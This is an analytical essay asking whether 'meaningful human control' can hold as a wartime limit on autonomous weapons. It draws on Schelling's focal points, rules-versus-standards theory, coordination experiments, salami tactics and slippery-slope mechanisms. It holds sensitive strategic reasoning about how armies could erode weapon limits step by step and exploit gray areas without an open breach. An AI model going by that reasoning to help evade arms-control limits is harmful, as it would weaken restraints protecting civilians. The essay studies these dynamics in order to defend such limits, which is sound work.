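# Whether "human control" is a clear enough limit on autonomous weapons to survive a war

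## Human control over weapons and the two kinds of rule

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Many governments say humans must keep control over the use of force as these weapons spread, and they usually state this requirement as a matter of degree. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners and diplomats have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. Each side in a war would gain by interpreting such phrases loosely, and it is unclear whether they would restrain anyone.

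A soldier might see an enemy tank across a field, launch a small attack drone and mark the tank on his screen. The drone's camera keeps it on course after the radio link drops out, but the soldier has chosen the target. The next day he might launch an identical drone with instructions to search a district for an hour and strike any armoured vehicle. He has still chosen the district, the hour and the kind of target, but at launch nobody knows which vehicle the drone will hit, when or where it will strike, or who will be standing nearby. It is unclear whether this is enough human control. If it is, a two-hour search would probably be acceptable too, and it is hard to say how long a search would be too long. A flat rule against drones that pick their own targets would forbid the second launch, though it would also forbid some harmless things.

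### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into steps, and the argument about human control is over who performs each one. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) lists the steps as finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging the target, then assessing the effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses broader categories. ICRC (2016) treated searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of "selecting", and called selection and attack the "critical functions" of a weapon. Four steps are enough for most purposes. Finding means noticing that something is there. Identifying means determining what it is, such as a tank or a tractor, and whose it is. Selecting means deciding to hit that particular object, and engaging means using force on it.

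Machines took over much of the early work of targeting long ago. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, even as a picture. A computer reports a contact, usually from radar, and the pilot decides whether to shoot based on the aircraft's height, speed and answer to an electronic friend-or-foe query. The pilot cannot check this data by eye, but Scharre and Horowitz still count this as human control because a person decided which aircraft to attack.

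A human is "in the loop" if they approve each target before the weapon engages it, "on the loop" if they watch the weapon select and fire and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they set the mission, launch the weapon and have no further say. These labels can mislead. Many homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch, yet Scharre and Horowitz place their users in the loop because a person picked the target beforehand. A human on the loop may have a stop button but lack the time or information to use it well. Proper supervision means a human watching a weapon or targeting system with the time, information and power to stop it.

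When a user only sets the mission, the weapon strikes when its sensors match a generalized "target profile". According to ICRC (2026), the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. The user still controls two settings. The engagement window is the time and area within which the weapon may select and strike targets after its last human authorization. The target class is the kinds of object or person that it may select for itself. For the soldier's second drone, the window was one hour and one district and the class was armoured vehicles, though he could have made either a little wider.

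### Weapons already on the range

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and armies have used weapons with some autonomy for generations. A mine, for example, goes off with no human in the loop. Scharre and Horowitz still treat ordinary mines separately because they are simple, stay put, and lie in a place, or at least a field, that somebody has recorded. They are more concerned about the encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. The torpedo then hunts for a target nearby.

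Homing weapons date from the Second World War. Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a propeller. A submarine crew had to find a ship and aim at it before firing, since a torpedo fired into empty sea would be wasted. The crew therefore selected the target and left the last part of the engagement to the torpedo.

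Air defence guns and missiles go further. Operators of systems such as the American Aegis and Patriot or the Dutch Goalkeeper set the criteria in advance, and the system can then fire on incoming threats by itself, because a barrage of missiles leaves no time to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems in service or development by 2015. The operators may be too late to prevent a first mistaken shot, but they can prevent the next, and they can physically shut the system down because they are on the same ship or base. These systems target rockets, missiles and aircraft, and do not search for people.

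The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area searching for a target, and it dives into any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, and a crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and flies at 185 kilometres an hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. Even without a better sensor, the extra time is enough to turn a weapon that hits the radar somebody chose into one that hits any matching radar it finds, which is also the difference between the soldier's two launches.

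Whether armies already have "autonomous weapons" therefore depends largely on whose definition is used. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that such weapons generally did not exist, with the Harpy as a rare exception. Sauer cites the Harpy, along with Patriot and the Phalanx gun on warships, as proof that the problem already exists. A newer case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Russia deployed it in February 2025, and reports that it can use AI to select and engage targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The disagreement is partly about definitions.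 CSIS has in mind a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The Harpy could select and engage targets in the early 1990s without the more advanced of these abilities.

A weapon's hardware also does not determine how much human control it is under. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising. In practice, the operator makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. That restraint is a matter of procedure, which a commander could change without changing the drone, so a limit on autonomy is mostly a limit on how weapons are used. Sauer notes that nobody can tell by inspecting a weapon from the outside how much it depends on a human.

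Even a target chosen by a human can scatter before the weapons reach it. Just Security describes a realistic case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected that formation, but if the drones searched the area for its tanks one by one, they would have to judge which of the tanks they found had belonged to it. It is unclear under the American definitions whether they may do this.

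### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe this difficulty as a choice between two kinds of limit. A bright-line rule, such as "no gas", is either broken or not. A graded standard, such as "appropriate" human judgment, requires enough of something that comes in degrees, and people must judge case by case how much is enough. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard.

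In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is set afterwards by whoever judges the act. A rule costs more to write because somebody has to study the cases in advance. A standard costs more to use because people have to guess what a judge would call reasonable, and judges have to work it out afresh in each case. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the law will apply. If F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving each time someone applies it, and n is the number of those occasions, the rule is cheaper once n × s exceeds F. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it demands.

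Simple rules fit some cases badly. A rule that a human must approve every strike would forbid a ship's gun from shooting down a missile in the three seconds available, even though doing so protects the crew and threatens no civilian. It would also permit an exhausted operator to press "approve" every few seconds without looking. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of timing. The bad fit comes from simplicity, and lawmakers can write a complicated rule in advance, with an exception for weapons that intercept missiles. The exception improves the fit but gives people something new to argue about, such as whether a fast boat with a crew aboard counts as an incoming threat.

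Two of Sauer's examples support the case for a standard. A frigate's defence system can count as under human control if it fires only at anti-ship missiles, in open sea, and runs in autonomous mode only for brief periods. An AI-aided gun on a tank in a city can count only if a human who understands the situation triggers every shell. No fixed number of seconds or square kilometres suits both weapons, but a graded standard can treat them differently without an exception for each. Sauer wants a legally binding duty to keep human control, so he does not see this variety as a reason to leave the matter to each army.

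War complicates Kaplow's comparison. In peacetime, a standard relies on courts, whose rulings gradually establish what "reasonable" means. Enemies have no court that can rule while they are fighting. Each commander judges his own case, and because only he knows what a closer check would have sacrificed, he can nearly always report that he exercised appropriate judgment. The number of decisions also favors a rule. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and interpreting a standard afresh at anything like that rate would take officers a great deal of time. But a rule needs a stable object, and the technology keeps changing. CSIS argues that the choice of targets is moving from the individual drone to the software that assigns work to many drones at once. A ban written only with drones in mind could miss that software, while a general demand for human judgment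 would cover it without a redraft.

### What it means for a limit to hold

A limit holds if both sides stay within it through a major war, even when breaking it would help them. The ban on poison gas largely held in this sense between the main powers in the Second World War. A limit can survive an isolated breach if both sides still treat it as a breach and such breaches do not become general practice. Signing a treaty does not prove that a limit will hold, and neither does complying in peacetime, when restraint is easy.

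To survive a war, a graded standard must also keep excluding what it excluded at the start, because armies can keep its wording while changing what it permits. Two armies might start a war with drones that search for tanks for ten minutes and finish it with drones that search for two days for anything that looks armed. If both call their human judgment "appropriate" throughout, neither ever admits a breach, but the standard has not held because it now permits searches it once excluded.

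Ordinary military needs put pressure on any such limit, most directly through jamming. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS notes that they fall out of the sky or drift off course when the enemy cuts it. A drone that can finish its mission without an operator avoids this problem. Autonomy also removes the delay in a remote operator's commands, and Sauer considers the wish to complete an attack at machine speed arguably the main motive for autonomy in weapons. Another motive is to reduce losses. By CSIS's account, a single strike with a small piloted drone in Ukraine occupies three to six people, and people near a front are easy to kill and require a lot of resources. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the effort to bring home its crew of two involved 155 aircraft. An army short of operators has a strong reason to assign more drones to each one,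 which leaves less attention for each drone.

Researchers in AI safety, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, care whether the limit holds because, if it fails, lethal decisions will pass to AI systems in the middle of a war, when armies have the least time to test them. The Harpy reacts to a radar signal, and an engineer can predict fairly exactly what will set it off. A system that has learned from examples to recognise "armoured vehicle" or "hostile soldier" is harder to predict, and the methods for controlling such systems remain imperfect. AI developers are already involved. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models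 in fully autonomous weapons.

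## Why enemies can keep a simple limit without an agreement

Two armies at war have no court to settle what their rules mean, and often no safe way to talk. Both may still be better off if neither uses a particular weapon. The economist Schelling (1980) concluded in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that enemies can settle on such a limit without negotiating, but usually only if it is simple enough for each side to guess that the other has it in mind. If he was right, bright-line rules have an advantage in war that they lack in peacetime.

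### Guessing where the enemy will stop

Schelling first explained why enemies may struggle to negotiate limits. A government that offers to discuss them during a war may look desperate, and neither side has much reason to trust the other's promises. Even before a war, one side may avoid the subject because it wants the other to fear a war without limits. Without talks, each side can only watch what the enemy does and guess where it will stop.

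Schelling gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too, so neither can rely on where either of them would like to wait. They need a place so obvious that each expects the other to expect it. Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people expect each other to choose because it stands out, even if they cannot communicate.

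He tried puzzles of this kind on small, informal groups. In one, two partners would win a prize if they named the same side of a coin; 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. In another, two people had to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. More than half of those asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. They lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station. It also helps if the meeting place is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who headed for the house all met, while the 4 who headed for a crossroads chose 4 different ones.

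Enemies, unlike the couple, want different outcomes, so Schelling added a conflict. Two commanders each want as much of a map as possible, but both want to avoid a battle. Each orders his troops to a line without knowing the other's order, and the troops clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and a similar share of their opponents did the same. The people who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. Of the 56 ways to pair one of them with an opponent who also ignored the river, only 1 avoided a clash. The map also had several roads, but nothing on it indicated which one to choose. Even a commander who got the poorer land had reason to accept the river, since he could not expect the enemy to stop anywhere else.

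### Why "no gas" is easier than "some gas"

Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from its alternatives in kind, not only in degree. One reason he gave is that a concession affects how much further the other side expects a bargainer to retreat. A bargainer who has been demanding 60% and drops to 50% can plausibly stop there, because an even split is an obvious place to stop. If he drops to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Likewise, retreating troops can expect the enemy to believe they will make a stand at a river, but not in the middle of a plain.

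Schelling applied this to poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was almost the only limit that each side could expect the other to think of. Allowing "some gas" would have left them to work out how much, where and in what circumstances. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and Schelling granted that some such limits might have made sense or treated the two sides more evenly. But each side would have had to guess which limit the other would propose, and a wrong first guess might have ruined the chance of any limit.

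Schelling restated the argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. He asked why an army that had allowed itself ten nuclear weapons would not use eleven, or twenty. If it could bomb an airfield with them, it could find a bridge that was nearly as good a target. The United States used no nuclear weapons in the Korean War, and Schelling thought a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to keep than using none.

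A difference of kind does not have to be physical. By the late 1950s some Americans argued that the smallest nuclear weapons were just another form of artillery. Schelling replied that this was an argument about what weapons do, whereas limits depend on what enemies expect of each other. Nuclear weapons were different for this purpose because people had come to treat them as different. National borders work the same way. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, but nobody could have overlooked an army crossing the border. This helps the case for a limit on autonomous weapons, because a drone does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose its target.

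Schelling thought a treaty helps mainly by giving both sides the same limit to think of. The European powers in the Second World War had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but he did not think their signatures explained their restraint. The protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and each side had a reason to keep it because the other could retaliate with gas.

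Schelling gave a similar explanation for the rules on prisoners and hospitals, though these fit less neatly with his preference for simple limits. They were detailed, down to how to mark a hospital's roof, and even governments run by war criminals followed them to a surprising extent. He pointed out that the countries had worked out the details in advance, when they could still talk. This offers some encouragement to supporters of a detailed agreement on human control. But a hospital roof is either marked or not, whereas two countries that sign a treaty requiring "appropriate" human judgment must each still guess how the other will interpret it.

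### A game with eleven limits

A small game shows why one conspicuous limit can work better than ten ordinary ones. Two sides each choose, without talking, how long a drone may search for its own targets. They can choose zero, meaning that no drone picks its own targets, or any of ten longer limits that differ only in length. If they choose the same limit, it holds and each side gets 10 points. If they choose different limits, each thinks the other is cheating, and both abandon all restraint and get nothing.

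If both choose blindly, they match one time in eleven. But perhaps the enemy chooses zero with probability p because it stands out, and otherwise picks at random among the other ten. Choosing zero then has an expected payoff of 10p. Choosing any particular one of the other limits has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − p)/10, which is 1 − p. Zero is therefore the better choice whenever

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11.

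An enemy choosing at random would pick zero one time in eleven. If a commander thinks the enemy is even slightly more likely to choose zero than any other limit, he should choose zero too. The enemy can reason the same way about him, which makes zero still more likely. If the probability that the enemy chooses zero reaches 0.6, and the other limits are equally likely, choosing zero has an expected payoff of 6, compared with 0.4 for each of the others.

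Two sides may settle on zero even when both would prefer a looser limit, because neither can tell which of the ten looser limits the other will choose. A shared zero might be worth only 6 to each side, because it also forbids some useful and harmless weapons, while any shared longer limit is still worth 10. If p is the chance that the other side chooses zero, then zero is the better choice whenever 6p > 1 − p, or p > 1/7.

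This advantage disappears if one of the ten also stands out. For example, both sides might think of one hour before any other length. When Schelling told people they could have any amount of money if they all named the same amount, 12 of 41 chose a million dollars and all but 3 chose a power of ten. A round number can thus be a focal point, and a treaty that named one would make it more prominent. A graded standard can't benefit from this because it names no number.

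### What retaliation adds

In this game neither side gains by leaving a limit that both have chosen. In a real war it often would, at least until the enemy responded. Say that each side gets 10 a month while both keep the limit. A side that secretly breaks it gets 15 a month until the enemy notices, and from then on both get 4 a month because the enemy has abandoned the limit too. The cheat gains 5 for every month before discovery and loses 6 for every month afterwards. If discovery takes one month, a single month of retaliation wipes out the gain. If it takes six months, the cheat has gained 30, and comes out behind only if the war lasts more than five months longer. (It matters that nobody knows when the war will end. If both sides knew which month would be the last, each would be tempted to cheat in that month, and then in the month before.)

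Retaliation therefore works best against a breach that the enemy can recognise quickly. Schelling described a peacetime scheme that lacked this clarity. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the base amounts, which would have required judgment, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A government that wanted to punish its enemy for using too little human judgment would have the same difficulty, because the two sides would have no agreed amount of judgment to measure from.

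Schelling thought simple limits hold partly because they are quickly recognized, and partly because an army that openly breaks one casts doubt on every other limit in the war. The two sides may not find a new limit in time to stop the fighting from spreading. He thought this danger could lead a government to accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules.

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012, 2014) studied a related problem in the laboratory. Groups of players had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffered a loss. Groups tended to cooperate when they knew the threshold and to fail when it was too uncertain. This may be because holding back a little is riskier when the threshold is known. If a group needs exactly 100 units and is about to reach them, a player who holds back one unit causes the whole loss.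 If the group is equally likely to need any amount from 51 to 150 units, holding back one unit adds only one chance in a hundred of causing it. An army that loosens its supervision a little, without knowing how much its enemy will tolerate, faces a similarly small risk each time. The comparison is imperfect because an enemy can choose its threshold and announce it.

### Focal points in the laboratory

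Economists have repeated Schelling's informal puzzles under controlled conditions, beginning with *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994). That paper studied pure coordination games, in which the players have no conflict and only want to match each other's choices. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the later work and concludes that people find focal points easily in such games.

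More options do not necessarily make it harder. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, gave 100 people 16 categories, such as sports and colours, and offered them money for naming the same item as an unseen partner. For half of the categories the players chose from a list of five items, and for the rest they could name anything. The measure of success was the chance that two players picked at random had given the same answer:

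c = Σ m(m − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here m is the number of people who gave a particular answer, N is the number of people who faced the question, and the sum runs over all the answers. People matched more often with free choice than with the list in six categories and less often in one, and there was no clear difference in the other nine. For sports, the chance of a match was 65% with the list and 85% without it, since most people thought of football. Under free choice, positive numbers had the lowest chance of a match of all 16 categories, at 18%. That is only one category in one experiment, but it most resembles choosing a number of hours or square kilometres.

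None of these players had anything to disagree about. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, added a conflict. In one of their games, two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. In the version without conflict, both earned $5 from either match. In the other versions, a match on one letter gave the first player a little more than the second, and a match on the other letter did the reverse. Isoni and colleagues report the results:

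| What the two players earn from a match | Share choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

The players would have matched half the time by tossing coins, so a difference of ten cents was enough to make them do worse than chance. At ten cents, the players who stood to gain from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were, so people on both sides gave way and failed to match. At the larger differences, most players on both sides chose the letter that favoured them. The stakes were small, and in another of the games they were imaginary. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* includes the instructions for that game, which asked people to imagine that they were playing with a University of Chicago student.

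Focal points remained more effective when players saw themselves as dividing up a set of objects. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) placed two discs of different value on a grid, one near each player's base. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claim, and if both claimed the same disc they got nothing. A disc's position did not affect its value. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the nearer one. Players secured an average of 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when the discs lay in neutral positions. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37% and 35%, so nearness hardly helped.

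In a later version, the players could see each other's claims and revise them for 90 seconds. They cared mostly about claiming all the money between them, and then about dividing it evenly. The position of the discs mattered only when there were several equally good ways to do both, and then it influenced who got the larger share. Schelling had expected focal points to shape open negotiations as well as silent ones, but this result suggests that he overestimated their influence on open ones. It gives some support to diplomats who hope to agree on a subtler limit before a war, while they can still talk.

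### From the laboratory to a war

The payoffs in a war are far more unequal than $5 and $5.10. An army that is short of drone operators, or whose enemy is good at jamming, gains more from autonomy than an army with neither problem. Enemies have still settled on tacit limits, which would almost never happen if the result of the X and Y game carried over directly. Schelling thought the absence of gas in the Second World War and the limits kept in Korea were better evidence than his puzzles.

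The gap may arise partly because X is a weak focal point. Only the alphabet distinguishes it from Y, whereas "no gas" differs from every amount of gas. How the two sides' interests conflict also matters. Isoni and colleagues describe a game in which a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and the wife enjoys the meal more than her husband wherever they go. Her payoff might be 17 and his 4. Players reached agreement more often in this game than in games where each side preferred a different outcome, so unequal payoffs hindered agreement less than conflicting preferences did. A ban that hurts one army more than the other could survive for the same reason, provided that the armies have no rival limit to argue for. A graded standard gives them many rival limits, because each side can favour the reading that suits its own weapons.

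States also differ from individual laboratory players with a few dollars at stake. Governments decide in groups, and in experiments pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small. But focal points helped players less when they did not know each other's payoffs, and governments at war rarely know exactly how much a limit disadvantages the enemy. Laboratory players also usually get one attempt, while armies can watch each other for months and adjust.

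Historians have been more critical of Schelling's assumption that enemies will read each other correctly. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a paper Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. It proposed that any nuclear weapons be chosen for the message they sent to Moscow, not for the targets they destroyed. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, later objected that if one side used 3 weapons, the other might use 6, and the first would then use 12. Gavin also traces the gradual bombing of North Vietnam partly to Schelling's ideas. These are serious reasons to doubt that governments can signal with measured amounts of force. They weaken the argument about gas less, because it includes the same warning that an enemy who sees three weapons go off cannot know whether there will be a fourth.

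### Whether "a human decides" is a difference of kind

Schelling proposed an exercise in which several people separately write out a limit on nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-none limits would match others, and that the rest would find few matches or none. If the exercise were about autonomous weapons, many people would probably write something like "a human decides", and very few would choose the same time limit in minutes.

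There is a good case that "human control" marks a difference of kind, because before any strike, either somebody chose that target or nobody did. This separates a soldier's launch at a marked tank from his launch of a weapon to search a district. The two launches may do identical damage, but so may a small nuclear weapon and a heavy artillery barrage, which countries still treat as different in kind.

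The opposing case is that "decides" can mean almost anything. The soldier who orders the search, the exhausted operator who keeps pressing "approve" and the commander whose swarm searches for scattered tanks can all truthfully say that a human decided. Whether that decision is meaningful depends on how much time, information and attention the human had, and these are all matters of degree.

Schelling warned that the main inhibition against using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear the first time somebody used one. Air defence systems and the Harpy already select targets for themselves, so armies have no unbroken record of leaving that decision to humans. Supporters of a rule that a human must decide could make an exception for weapons that shoot down missiles, or apply the rule only to attacks on people. Either limit would still be a difference of kind. But with several such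 limits to choose from, armies may have trouble settling on the same one, as people did when they saw several roads on Schelling's map.

A more exact version, such as "a human picks each target before the weapon strikes it", would be closer in clarity to "no gas" because it specifies what the human has to decide. It would still be much harder to enforce by retaliation. Troops usually find out quickly that they are under a gas attack, but they often cannot tell whether a person or a computer chose them as a drone's target. A side might therefore break the rule unnoticed for far longer than the six months in the example above.

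Schelling advised that when nobody can check a promise, the parties should tie the bargain to something observable, even if it is not what they care about. For example, a company that cannot measure a salesman's effort pays him a commission on his sales. An enemy can sometimes observe how long a drone circles and how far it flies, so armies could limit those instead. But both are matters of degree, so the two sides would somehow have to settle on a number beforehand.

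## How a limit gives way in small, hard-to-see steps

An army that wants more from its drones can loosen a limit on them without openly breaking it. For example, it can let them search a little longer than they did last month. If the enemy does not respond, the longer search becomes ordinary practice, and the army can extend it again. Slippage is the loss of a limit through steps that are each too small for anyone to treat as a breach. A standard such as "appropriate" human judgment is especially vulnerable to slippage because no single step takes an army from enough judgment to obviously too little.

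### From two minutes to a day

Imagine that two armies start a war with drones that may search for two minutes after a human's last authorization. Neither can time the other's drones exactly, so each treats any increase of up to 50% as the same practice. Three minutes passes without comment, and then four and a half. After n such steps the engagement window is 2 × 1.5ⁿ minutes. It exceeds 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, once

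1.5ⁿ > 720, or n > ln 720 / ln 1.5 ≈ 16.2.

The seventeenth step therefore takes the window past a day, to nearly 33 hours. At one step a month, that would take less than a year and a half. Closer observation slows the process but does not stop it:

| Largest increase that passes as "the same" | Steps from two minutes to more than 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 100% | 10 |

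The delay can still matter. Seventy monthly steps would take almost six years, about as long as the Second World War.

These figures all assume that each side compares the enemy's drones with what they did last month. If both sides kept comparing them with the original two minutes, neither would let anything longer than three minutes pass. A written number makes that comparison easy, but people tend to judge what is "appropriate" by recent practice, which changes.

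An army can also loosen several settings slightly at once. It might lengthen the search by 20%, enlarge the area by 20%, add 20% more kinds of target and give each supervisor 20% more drones. Each change looks minor, but together they multiply to 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so by this crude measure the drones have about twice the freedom they had before.

Supporters of graded standards can reasonably reply that such a standard can include a fixed point. It might require the window to be short enough that what the commander knew at launch will still be true when the weapon strikes. A 33-hour search of a town would fail that test even if an army had reached that length gradually. This is much better than the bare word "appropriate". But the commander still decides how quickly his information goes out of date, and he has strong reason to be optimistic.

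### Why the enemy lets a step pass

Political scientists call this way of advancing "salami tactics". The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s that he had made his rivals abandon more and more of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the term as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis. In a fait accompli, one side changes the situation without asking, and the other must accept the change or start a confrontation to undo it. The article's two case studies, the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine, are about territory, but an army whose enemy has started flying longer searches faces a similar choice.

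In the article's model, the rival accepts a step when retaliation would cost more than the present and future influence it could expect to save. Some invented numbers show why this favours the side taking the steps. Each of the 17 extensions costs the enemy 2 units of military advantage. Retaliation costs 10 units, but it reverses the latest extension and prevents any more. Nobody would spend 10 to save 2. An enemy who foresaw all 17 steps would be facing a loss of 34 and would retaliate immediately, but at the first step he can only guess. If p is the chance that the other 16 steps will follow, retaliation pays when

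2 + 32p > 10, or p > 1/4.

Waiting for proof is dangerous because there is less left to save with each step. By the fourteenth step the enemy can be certain of the pattern, but only four extensions, worth 8 units, are still at stake, so retaliation is no longer worthwhile.

*Salami Tactics* identifies five conditions that make the method attractive: retaliation would also hurt the rival, reversal is unlikely, the step itself takes few resources, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the side taking them expects more gains. Longer drone searches meet these conditions fairly well. A software update takes few resources, and once thousands of drones have it, the enemy cannot confirm that an army has gone back to the old version. An army can present the change as a modest answer to jamming, or blame a malfunction if anyone objects. Schelling described this last trick, in which someone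 tests a commitment and, if he meets resistance, pretends the trespass was an accident.

The comparison with territory fails for retaliation. A country that loses an island cannot retaliate by taking the same island, but an army that sees its enemy allow longer searches can lengthen its own. This is the easiest way to retaliate, and it seems fair. But it also establishes longer searches as normal for both sides. So although retaliation in kind helps to protect a rule like "no gas", it can speed up the loss of a limit that is a matter of degree.

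Vague limits also attract this kind of testing. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) used case studies of the Berlin Blockade and the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that governments look for gray areas in each other's red lines, the limits they set to deter an opponent, and take as much as they can without crossing them. He also collected data on every seizure of land by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds were in a geographical gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. This figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all frontiers that were ambiguous, but Altman's explanation that taking disputed ground is less likely to provoke a war is plausible.

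A rule about human control would have gray areas. It might be unclear whether an operator can approve a list of 20 targets at once, whether a drone can switch to a second tank when the first has gone, or whether a pickup truck with a machine gun counts as an armoured vehicle. Vagueness about what counts as a breach only makes it easier for the enemy to push past the limit, although a government can usefully be vague about how it will punish a breach, since uncertainty may make the enemy cautious.

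The American research organisation RAND (2016) concluded that states can use measures short of war to stretch thresholds for aggressive behaviour, whether those thresholds are tacit, stated or even negotiated.

### How an army talks itself into the next step

Somebody inside the army also has to agree to each extension. Its lawyers and senior officers may sincerely want to keep humans in control and still approve all 17. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh studied how this happens in domestic politics and law in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defined a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision that someone likes makes others more likely to take a later decision that person opposes. A sensible line between the two decisions helps little unless those others choose to draw it there.

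Of the several mechanisms Volokh distinguished, falling cost fits weapons best. He imagined a town voting on street cameras. One-fifth of the voters want no cameras, one-fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three-fifths want cameras with it. But 30% of the voters in each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore fails with 42% of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56%. A few years later the cameras are up and their cost no longer matters, so 60% vote to add face recognition. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

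Drones could go the same way. An army under heavy jamming buys a camera and a small computer for each drone so that the drone can stay on a tank a soldier has already marked. Much of the same equipment can be used to look for tanks that nobody has marked. An army that would at first have rejected the cost and risk of a drone that searches for its own targets may later need only new software. By then it will also have experience with the old software, which makes the next version seem safer.

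Volokh described another way vague rules widen, which he called small change tolerance. Judges applying a vague rule can reach a range of decisions that most observers would find reasonable. A ruling close to earlier ones gets little scrutiny, because people are busy and don't want to seem petty. Judges are also used to defending each decision as consistent with precedent, so they may come to describe the rule as having been that broad all along. Military lawyers who review new weapons and new uses of old ones work under similar pressures. They would probably examine a request to go from two minutes to a day much more closely than a request to go from 40 minutes to an hour.

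Existing practice can also change what people think is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides took the ruling for granted and argued only about whether the internet was comparable. Volokh suggested, as an unproven guess, that this happens more often when a subject is complicated, few people have strong feelings about it and the public trusts the institutions in charge. Targeting software is complicated, but many people feel strongly about killer robots.

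Early decisions also create groups with an interest in later ones. In Volokh's example, a country legalises marijuana but bans advertisements for it, and then faces a large marijuana industry that wants to advertise. Drone manufacturers and drone units could similarly want looser limits on autonomy. A wartime army that has relied on searching drones for a year may also have stopped training enough operators to approve every strike, so even a general who regrets the change cannot reverse it quickly.

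One of Volokh's mechanisms would help a limit hold. Some people who dislike a law support strict enforcement once it exists, because they dislike seeing it flouted more than they dislike the law itself. Governments that argued against a ban on autonomous weapons might take the same view if the ban passed anyway.

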